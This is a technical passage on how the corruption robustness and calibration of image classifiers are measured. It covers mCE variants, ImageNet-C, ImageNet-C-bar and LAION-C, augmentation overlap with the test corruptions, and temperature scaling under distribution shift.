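Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet depends on how one measures the loss. A third option is the share of originally correct answers that a classifier loses. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure of this kind. On Gaussian noise, the three options give these results:

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
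|---|---|---|
| Error on noisy images | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Rise in error over clean images | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |
| Fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 80% | 62% |

ResNet-50 looks slightly worse on the second measure and much better on the third. AlexNet's accuracy on clean images is only 56.5%, so corruption can raise its error by at most 56.5 points. A classifier that guesses at random on every image has a relative mCE of zero, so relative mCE means little without the clean error.

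Corruption turns some wrong answers into right ones, which complicates the third measure because the fall in accuracy understates how many correct answers a classifier loses. Zimmerli and colleagues compared the two calculations for 36 models under 19 other kinds of image change and found an average difference of 3.09 percentage points.

Another approach compares a classifier with others of similar clean accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes a score called effective robustness:

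$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{2}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{1}(f)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the altered ones. The function $\beta$, fitted to the results of many other models, predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. A positive score means that the classifier is more accurate on altered images than $\beta$ predicts. The score accounts for better classifiers having more accuracy to lose, but it depends on which models were used to fit $\beta$.

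The choice of measure also affects rankings of newer systems. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images under 49 types of corruption, and calculates mCE with another reference model in place of AlexNet. The Qwen models, which are accurate on clean images, tend to do well on mCE. The InternVL3.5 models do better on a measure that compares the accuracy each model loses to corruption with the accuracy it gains from having the image at all.

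The error on corrupted images is usually the most relevant of these figures for someone choosing a classifier, because it shows how often the classifier will be wrong. The relative measures are more useful to researchers who want to know whether a new method helps with corruption in particular.

### What the averages leave out

An average can hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's error is about 32% under brightness changes and 77% under impulse noise. Model rankings can also change with the corruption. VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a lower mCE than ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 makes fewer errors under frosted glass blur, elastic transformation and pixelation.

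Averaging over severities also hides differences. *SwordBench* (2026) measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, for each corruption at each severity. Gaussian noise visibly reduced its accuracy from severity 3 onwards, and shot noise from severity 4.

The mCE also gives every corruption equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but nobody has supplied those frequencies, and they would differ between cameras. ResNet-50's overall average error is 61%. If all five severities were equally common, its expected error would be about 40% for a camera whose pictures were affected equally by brightness changes and JPEG compression, and about 74% for one whose pictures were affected equally by the three types of noise.

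Even with equal weights, some corruptions influence the average score more than others. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found that a model's average result on ImageNet-C is more closely related to its robustness to blur than to brightness. Four of the 15 corruptions are blurs, and a model that is robust to one of them is probably more robust to the others.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adds another set of weights. One percentage point of error under brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors under brightness. These weights can change which model ranks higher, though they reflect the strengths and weaknesses of a network that hardly anyone uses any more. For example, in a test with only these two corruptions, model A might have errors of 30% on brightness and 70% on impulse noise, and model B 36% and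 63%. B has the lower average error, 49.5% against 50%, but A has the lower mCE, 64.5 against 66.0.

### Different scores under the same name

Several papers use the name mCE for something else:

- *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) divides by the errors of its own baseline model, which therefore scores 1.000.
- *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline that is always wrong and averages over 19 corruptions.
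- *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) doesn't divide by a baseline at all. By its formulas, ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise would score 70.9 instead of 80, and its relative score would be 47.0 instead of 104.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the mCE formula in a form that allows any baseline. An mCE is therefore meaningful only when a paper names the baseline and corruptions used.

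### The case for plain accuracy

A table of accuracy by corruption and severity avoids most of these problems. Readers can use it to calculate the mCE with AlexNet or any other baseline, or to weight the corruptions to suit their own cameras, whereas they cannot recover the 75 accuracies from an mCE. Each accuracy is also precise enough to be useful, because it comes from 50,000 images and so has a 95% margin of sampling error of less than half a percentage point.

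Testers also need plain accuracy to evaluate confidence. They can compare an average confidence of 0.7 with an accuracy of 70%, but not with a corruption error of 80. Accuracy falls as severity rises, so they need results for each severity level to see whether confidence falls too.

Readers still need a description of the test to interpret a plain accuracy score. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports accuracy on all 15 corruptions, but only at severity 5, so its results should look worse than an average over all severities. It also describes resizing and cropping the images in every dataset, which would trim the published ImageNet-C files a second time. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Omitting it makes an average look better.

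### Scores of recent models

*DINOv3* (2025) compares nine large vision models on mCE. Each model is left unchanged, and one simple layer on top of it, trained on the labelled ImageNet training images, assigns its output to one of the 1,000 categories. The last column, calculated from AlexNet's published errors, is the approximate mCE each model would have if corruption caused no additional errors.

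| Model | What the model learned from | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 7B | Images without labels | 88.4 | 19.6 | 15 |
| PEcore G | Images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 | 14 |
| DINOv2 g | Images without labels | 87.3 | 24.1 | 16 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 g | Outputs of other vision models | 88.0 | 27.1 | 16 |
| AIMv2 3B | Images with text | 87.9 | 29.5 | 16 |
| SigLIP 2 g | Images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 | 14 |
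| Web-DINO 7B | Images without labels | 85.9 | 31.2 | 18 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | Images with text | 87.9 | 33.0 | 16 |
| Franca g | Images without labels | 84.8 | 40.0 | 20 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 85% on corrupted images, compared with about 39% for ResNet-50 in 2019. DINOv3 would make most of its remaining errors on clean images too. If corruption had not lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, its mCE would have been about 31 instead of 76.7.

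Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of the mCE ranking. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is about 10 points higher. The number of training images doesn't explain the differences either. Zimmerli and colleagues list 142 million images for DINOv2 and 22 billion for the SigLIP 2 models they tested, yet DINOv2 has the lower mCE.

The comparison with 2019 is not exact. The recent models take images 448 or 512 pixels wide, while the published ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide. The testers also used the clean ImageNet validation images to choose the training settings for the added layer, and ImageNet-C consists of altered versions of those same photographs. This probably makes little difference because the layer is so simple. A larger uncertainty is that the models' training data may have already included similar corruptions.

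At each severity, Zimmerli and colleagues drew 100,000 images from across 19 corruptions and counted how many of a model's correct answers became wrong. The four CLIP models in the table are the same size and, unlike the two BEiTv2 models, had no extra training on ImageNet labels.

| Model | Training images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MetaCLIP data | 400 million | 10.4% | 18.7% | 25.8% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
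| CLIP, larger MetaCLIP data | 2.5 billion | 8.5% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| CLIP, DFN data | 2 billion | 6.7% | 13.5% | 19.3% | 28.7% | 41.6% |
| CLIP, EVA02 version | 2 billion | 5.4% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 29.6% |
| BEiTv2 B, ImageNet only | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| BEiTv2 B, larger ImageNet | 14 million | 6.6% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 20.7% | 31.1% |

The two CLIP models with 2 billion training images differ by 1.3 percentage points at severity 1 and by 12 points at severity 5, so a test on mild corruption alone would have shown them as nearly equal. The BEiTv2 model with 1.2 million images loses a smaller share of its correct answers at severity 5 than three of the four CLIP models do, although its extra training on ImageNet labels makes the comparison uneven. Over the five severities, it loses an average of 19.6% of its correct answers. This figure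 is not comparable to DINOv3's mCE of 19.6, which is a ratio to AlexNet's errors.

These losses are larger than *LAION-C* suggests. It reports only a minimal drop in accuracy across severities for large current models, with average accuracy on ImageNet-C staying close to or above 60%. The two studies tested different models, and part of the comparison in *LAION-C* used 16 broad categories, which is an easier task.

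## Checking that the corruptions are new to the model

DINOv3's accuracy of about 85% on ImageNet-C may come from recognising objects so well that unfamiliar damage hardly matters, or from training on images that were already blurred, noisy or compressed. A model that generalises should also handle untested kinds of damage, such as glare, whereas one that has only trained on blurred images may handle blur well and still fail on glare.

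Models can get this practice in two ways. Developers alter training images on purpose, and images collected from the web often arrive damaged.

### How AugMix alters training images

Developers call random changes to training images data augmentation. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a method that blends several altered copies of a photograph. It picks one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the photograph, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour shades, and applies them one after another. It does this three times, each time starting from the original, and blends the results:

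$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original and $c_i(x)$ is one of the three altered copies. The weights $w_i$ are random numbers that add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Some of the original usually shows through, which keeps the object recognisable.

During training, the network processes the original and two such blends, which gives three sets of probabilities: $p$, $p'$ and $p''$. The training loss penalises a wrong answer on the original and any disagreement between the three:

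$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log p_y + \frac{\lambda}{3}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,M)\bigr]$$

$M$ is the average of the three sets, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/M_k)$ measures how far $p$ is from $M$. The term in brackets is zero when the three sets are identical, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

With ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. To avoid training on the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur.

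### Similar effects under different names

Mintun and colleagues argue that removing training operations that share a name with a test corruption is not enough to make that corruption new to the model. Several shifted copies of a photograph, laid over one another, look like motion blur even without a blur function. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained with geometric changes such as shifts did much better on motion blur, while networks trained with colour changes did not improve. AugMix's results on ImageNet-C fit this pattern. Its second-largest gain was on motion blur, where the corruption error fell from 84 to 66, behind only contrast, where it fell from 79 to 58.

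To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each image change $t$ by its average effect on the features in a network's last hidden layer, $f(t)$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\,\bigl\|f(a) - \bar{f}_c\bigr\|$$

where $a$ runs over a large random sample of the method's changes and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average effect of the corruption. The formula takes the closest change, not the average one, because a few similar examples can be enough. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

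They then tried all 512 combinations of nine basic operations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so augmentations closer to the corruption generally went with fewer errors. Brightness was an exception.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C by their measure. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C), includes sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The researchers chose severities that made the set about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50, and fixed the selection method before looking at results for any special augmentation.

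The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50, with all corruptions applied in memory. The last column, calculated from these errors, is the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the improvement on ImageNet-C, both relative to ordinary training.

| Training method | Main change to training images | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
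| Ordinary | Standard changes only | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | Operations chosen by automatic search | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repainting in artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | Blends of altered copies | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | Noise learned by a second network | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Changes to an image's internal representation | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
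| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both of the above | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only 13%. This makes sense, since Patch Gaussian trains the network on one of the test corruptions. The last three methods use pre-trained models with other training settings, so their percentages are less reliable.

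Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and three of them made fewer errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new set is not simply harder. The model whose error rate rose most, from 38.1% to 39.2%, had been pre-trained on roughly labelled web images. Exposure to those images could explain the increase, but a rise of about one percentage point in one model is weak evidence.

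The choice of corruptions also affects the results. One of the ten, blue sample noise, resembles impulse noise, and every augmentation method reduced the error on it. When blue sample noise and the checkerboard are excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix still does clearly better, at 54.3%.

### LAION-C's six distortions

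Many recent models train on images from across the web. LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, has versions with about 400 million and 2 billion images. You can't tell from a developer's augmentation code what blur and noise the images in such a collection already contain. *LAION-C* claims that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such data, and offers a replacement with six artificial distortions at five levels.

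| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a picture of similar colour | 4 × 4 tiles | 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Slides random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
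| Stickers | Covers it with 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

The test uses 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, because people cannot easily choose among 1,000 categories. Each has 273 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, and distorting these photographs produced 131,040 images. The researchers removed photographs that showed objects from two categories. They tested 58 models and 19 people.

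The people completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. They earned a bonus for high accuracy.

### Is ImageNet-C closer to web images?

*LAION-C* gives three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to web data than LAION-C is:

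- A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms easily finds similar-looking images.
- On versions of the two tests with the same 16 categories, models reach a plateau of high accuracy on ImageNet-C, but score lower and differ more on LAION-C.
- The feature distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search found blurred and noisy images in LAION but did not measure how common they are. Their exact share may matter little, since Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar images can be enough.

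The feature distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), here computed from the features of a CLIP model. For two collections of images, $A$ and $B$, it compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B - 2(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A distance of 70 is clearly larger than one of 40, but FID compares whole collections, not individual images. In Mintun and colleagues' experiment, the distance between averages predicted error poorly, and the distance to the closest training example predicted it better. LAION could be far from the mosaics on average and still contain thousands of them. Photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular online, so they are probably rare in LAION rather than absent. Part of each distance must also come from subject matter, because LAION contains far more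 than 16 kinds of object. Measuring the distance between LAION and the undistorted photographs would show how much.

### Difficulty is not novelty

The comparison of accuracies is the weakest of the three. The researchers set the top level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing, so low scores were part of the design. They justify using difficulty as a proxy for newness by arguing that if a model nearly solves a test, either the test is not truly new to it or the model generalises very well. They also argue that a test on which the same models do much worse is probably newer to them.

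A model without web training also does much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a vision transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 49.8% on ImageNet-C at severity 5, but 16.2% on LAION-C at level 3. Web training cannot explain this gap of more than 30 percentage points.

A better argument comes from training a model on the distortions themselves. *LAION-C* took a large vision transformer, first trained on 2 billion LAION images, and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%. The last two columns of this table show the change for each distortion. "Best model" means the highest accuracy among the 18 models in the detailed results. All figures are percentages.

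| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | Large transformer | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

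The images evidently still contain enough information to classify most of them, but the model had not yet learned to use it, as one would expect if the distortions were new to it. Training the same model on the ImageNet-C corruptions would complete the comparison. The gain should be small if the model has already learned to handle those corruptions from web images.

### Models and people on LAION-C

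The most accurate model overall, EVA-G, got 67.5% right, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Current models probably do better. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but they came from different people, because each person saw only two of the six distortions.

The models' lead comes mostly from the luminance checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object, where the best model is far ahead of the best person. On mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, the two are within five points of each other. These are effectively ties, because each person saw about 300 images per distortion, which gives their score a margin of sampling error of almost six points.

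With the shapes and stickers, models may be using what remains of the background, as *LAION-C* suggests, rather than seeing the object better. On average, the shapes cover 62% of the object at level 1 and 93% at level 5, and the stickers cover 66% to 92%. This is close to the problem with severe crops, where the label may describe something that is no longer visible. Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Their agreement was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap in mistakes than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images.

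The time limit may have lowered people's scores on LAION-C. Zimmerli and colleagues gave six people as long as they wanted to classify photographs behind partly transparent geometric patterns. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% even on the hardest setting. That task was easier, because the ten categories were very different and people could see through the masks, but the result suggests that the LAION-C scores are below the limit of human vision.

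### How much does exposure explain?

An experiment with sketches suggests that similar training images explain only part of the success of web-trained models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. They then removed the 8.3 million LAION images that were more similar to a drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy would get about 14%.

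Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that many other drawings stayed in the training data. A model could learn about sketches from drawings of cats and apply that to sketches of dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) is stricter and builds subsets of LAION that exclude all images in a test set's style. Both approaches deal with style rather than corruption. The equivalent experiment for ImageNet-C would be to train a model on web images without any blurred, noisy or heavily compressed ones.

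The number of training images is a poor guide to a model's exposure to corruptions. Across the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, ten times more training data was associated with an accuracy drop about 3 percentage points smaller, averaged over six kinds of image change, compared with about 13 points smaller for ten times more parameters. However, if a small share of blurred images is enough, a model may learn most of what it needs about blur long before it has seen a billion images.

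Models can still lose accuracy on corruptions they have been exposed to. *SwordBench* found that CLIP does so under strong noise, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bao and colleagues on one possible reason. As corruption gets stronger, CLIP's features for different images move closer together, both within and between classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

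Models trained on web data have probably seen most of the types of corruption in ImageNet-C, so the test can no longer show that they handle unfamiliar ones. Researchers don't yet know how much of the models' accuracy comes from this exposure.

### Do artificial distortions matter in practice?

A buyer who wants to know how a classifier handles fog will learn more from images of fog, even if the model has seen fog before, than from a mosaic of other people's photographs, which no ordinary camera produces. In that case the model's familiarity with fog is an advantage, and ImageNet-C is still useful.

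*LAION-C* accepts that its distortions are highly artificial, but argues that anything realistic is probably online already, so only artificial distortions can stand in for unexpected ones. The distortions are also meant to test general abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or ignoring misleading local detail. This is a reasonable defence of LAION-C as a test of generalisation, but it does not show that a good score predicts accuracy on any particular kind of unforeseen damage.

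The two tests also rank models similarly. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that the tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

Results on ImageNet-C and LAION-C can differ greatly. Yang, Chen and Huang tested methods that keep adjusting a model during the test, without labels. One of them, Tent, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but lowered it on LAION-C from 16.2% to 0.8%. Tent trains the model to be more certain of its own predictions, which probably does harm when most of them are wrong. The drop may therefore be due more to LAION-C's difficulty than to the novelty of its corruptions, but testing only on ImageNet-C would have missed it.

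Other work from 2026 still relies on ImageNet-C. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses it as one of its tests of distribution shift. *StableVLA* (2026), which tests robot-control models, applies the same types of corruption and calls the result "strictly zero-shot" because the models did not train on them. But the training included colour jitter, which normally changes brightness and contrast, two of the test corruptions. The claim also doesn't cover images that the models' components saw before that training.

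### A procedure for testers

Start with the training data, and include every stage of training, not just the last:

- Which random changes did the developers apply? Compare examples of the altered images with the test corruptions by eye, and count a close resemblance as overlap even if the names differ.
- Did any stage use web images? If so, assume that the model has seen blur, noise and compression unless the developers filtered them out.
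- Did the test photographs themselves appear in training? Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 0.14% of ImageNet validation images in LAION-400M and of 2.67% in ImageNet's own training set, so this is usually a small problem.

The next step is to add a second test set. ImageNet-C-bar suits models trained only on ImageNet, because it has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-C and is about as difficult. For a web-trained model, LAION-C is the better choice, together with a version of ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 categories. Results for geometric shapes and stickers should be reported separately, since those distortions hide most of the object. The second set stays new only if nobody tunes the model on it. If the classifier is meant for a particular camera, a sample of that camera's bad pictures is also worth adding.

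The results are easier to interpret alongside those of a reference model, such as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with only cropping and mirroring. Testing both models on both sets shows how much of the new model's advantage remains on the second. A large remaining advantage supports a claim of generalisation. If the two sets are about equally hard, a small one suggests that the new model benefited from the first set's resemblance to its training data. LAION-C differs in difficulty, so a drop there is harder to interpret.

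If these checks can't rule out that the model saw the 15 corruptions in training, the tester can report its accuracy and calibration on them but should not call them unseen. A model may be well calibrated on blur, for example, only because it trained on blurred images.

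## Measuring confidence on corrupted images

A classifier's loss of accuracy on noisy or foggy images does less harm if its confidence falls too. Testers check this by comparing confidence with accuracy on every corrupted version of the test set. ImageNet-C studies from 2019, 2021 and 2025 reached quite different results, partly because the networks had changed and partly because expected calibration error (ECE) can improve for the wrong reason.

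### The procedure

Many classifiers are miscalibrated even on clean images, so testers usually also measure them with a correction. The standard one, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's scores by the same number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The largest score stays the largest, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled images kept out of training.

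A test on ImageNet-C then has four steps:

1. Set aside some clean validation images and fit the temperature on them. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 10,000 of the 50,000 images for this. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 5,000.
2. Remove all corrupted copies of those images from the test, as both studies did, so that no photograph helps to set the temperature and then to judge it.
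3. Run the classifier on the remaining clean images and on all 75 corrupted versions, with and without the correction. Keep the temperature fixed throughout.
4. Calculate accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and a proper score (NLL or Brier) for each version, then average each of them over the corruptions at each severity.

Developers have to fit the temperature on clean images because they rarely have labelled examples of the fog or noise that will affect images in use. Fitting a new temperature at each severity is still useful for diagnosing overconfidence, since a more overconfident model needs a higher temperature. Minderer and colleagues used this method to compare models.

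In the last step, the tester calculates ECE for each corruption before averaging, because mixing the images first can hide errors in confidence. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.6 on every image and gets 70% of foggy images and 50% of noisy images right. Its ECE is 0.10 on each set. If the tester mixes equal numbers of foggy and noisy images, accuracy is 60% and the ECE is zero.

### ResNet-50 in 2019

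Ovadia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They compared the plain network with several methods meant to improve its confidence. One was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Another was dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. For dropout, they averaged the results of 128 runs on each image.

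The table gives medians over the corrupted versions. It also gives the upper quartile of ECE, the value that a quarter of the versions exceed.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median Brier score | Median NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 | 3.046 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 | 2.446 |

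These Brier scores must be sums over the categories, not averages.

Temperature scaling helped least where the network was worst calibrated. It reduced the lower quartile of ECE by 46%, from 0.057 to 0.031, but the median by only 29% and the upper quartile by 21%. The ensemble reduced all three by between 61% and 69%. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean images does not guarantee good calibration on shifted ones.

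The dropout results show why the procedure includes a proper score. Dropout had a much better median ECE than the plain network, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But its Brier score and NLL were both slightly worse, so its probabilities were less useful overall, probably because it was less accurate. The ensemble was best on all three measures.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many parameters as one network, so its advantage might have come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks trained on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Ensembles need more computation, since every member has to process every image, but five members gave most of the benefit.

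### Newer architectures in 2021

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Minderer and colleagues compared such networks with two newer designs that don't use convolutions. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but with simpler layers. The study covered 180 models from 16 families.

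On ImageNet-C, classification error and ECE generally rose with severity, as in 2019, but the ECE of ViT and MLP-Mixer rose more slowly than other families' did, before and after temperature scaling. The paper plots these results and gives numbers in its text only for clean images. On those, a large ViT had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had 19.4% and 0.010. Larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

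The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a ResNet-based family, first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had an ECE on clean images of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They suggested that architecture was a major cause. However, their results for the two larger training sets came from clean images, and later work on medical images suggests otherwise.

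EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the one family that did not fit the pattern. It was underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell as the corruption got stronger. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families.

Minderer and colleagues traced this to label smoothing, a training method that none of the other families used. Normally, the training target for an image is a probability of 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing moves a small share $\lambda$ of the probability to all $C$ categories equally:

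$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$ and 1,000 categories, the target for the right category is about 0.95, so the network learns to be less confident on every image, clear or not. A test of the explanation used copies of another EfficientNet trained with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling fitted on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

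### Networks that start underconfident

By 2025, the exception had become more common. Hekler and colleagues tested three older models (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, a later transformer) and three models published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). They used all 19 corruptions, for a total of 95 corrupted versions.

On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The newer models' miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, and temperature scaling removed most of it. Scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

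As corruption grew stronger, the ECE of the older models rose and that of the newer models fell. The same split appeared without artificial corruption on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected in the same way as the original validation images. The newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on these photographs than on the original images, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

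On badly corrupted images, temperature scaling made calibration worse for some of the newer models. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no scaling. Three other, more complex corrections also made calibration worse at these severities. EVA is underconfident on clean images, so fitting the temperature on them makes it more confident on all images, including badly corrupted ones where its confidence had been about right.

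Even when temperature scaling made their calibration worse, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older models did after correction. ResNet-50 and ViT still benefited from temperature scaling on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption. Temperature scaling worked well for it on ImageNet-V2 but made its calibration worse on ImageNet-A.

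Two abstracts of the study are in circulation. Hekler and colleagues call the newer networks "foundation models" in one and "current-generation models" in the other, and only the second mentions medical images. In both, they report the reversal and say that corrections fail under severe shift.

Other settings fitted on clean images can also fail on corrupted ones. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) examines classifiers that give a list of possible labels, with a threshold set so that the list contains the right label at a chosen rate. The method can guarantee that rate on clean images but not on ImageNet-C. Under brightness changes at severity 3, 84.1% of the lists contained the right label and 6.3% were empty. Under contrast reduction at severity 5, 5.3% contained it and 75.7% were empty. The average length fell from 1.35 labels to 0.32, which someone unaware of the empty lists might mistake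 for greater precision.

### How the gap can shrink by accident

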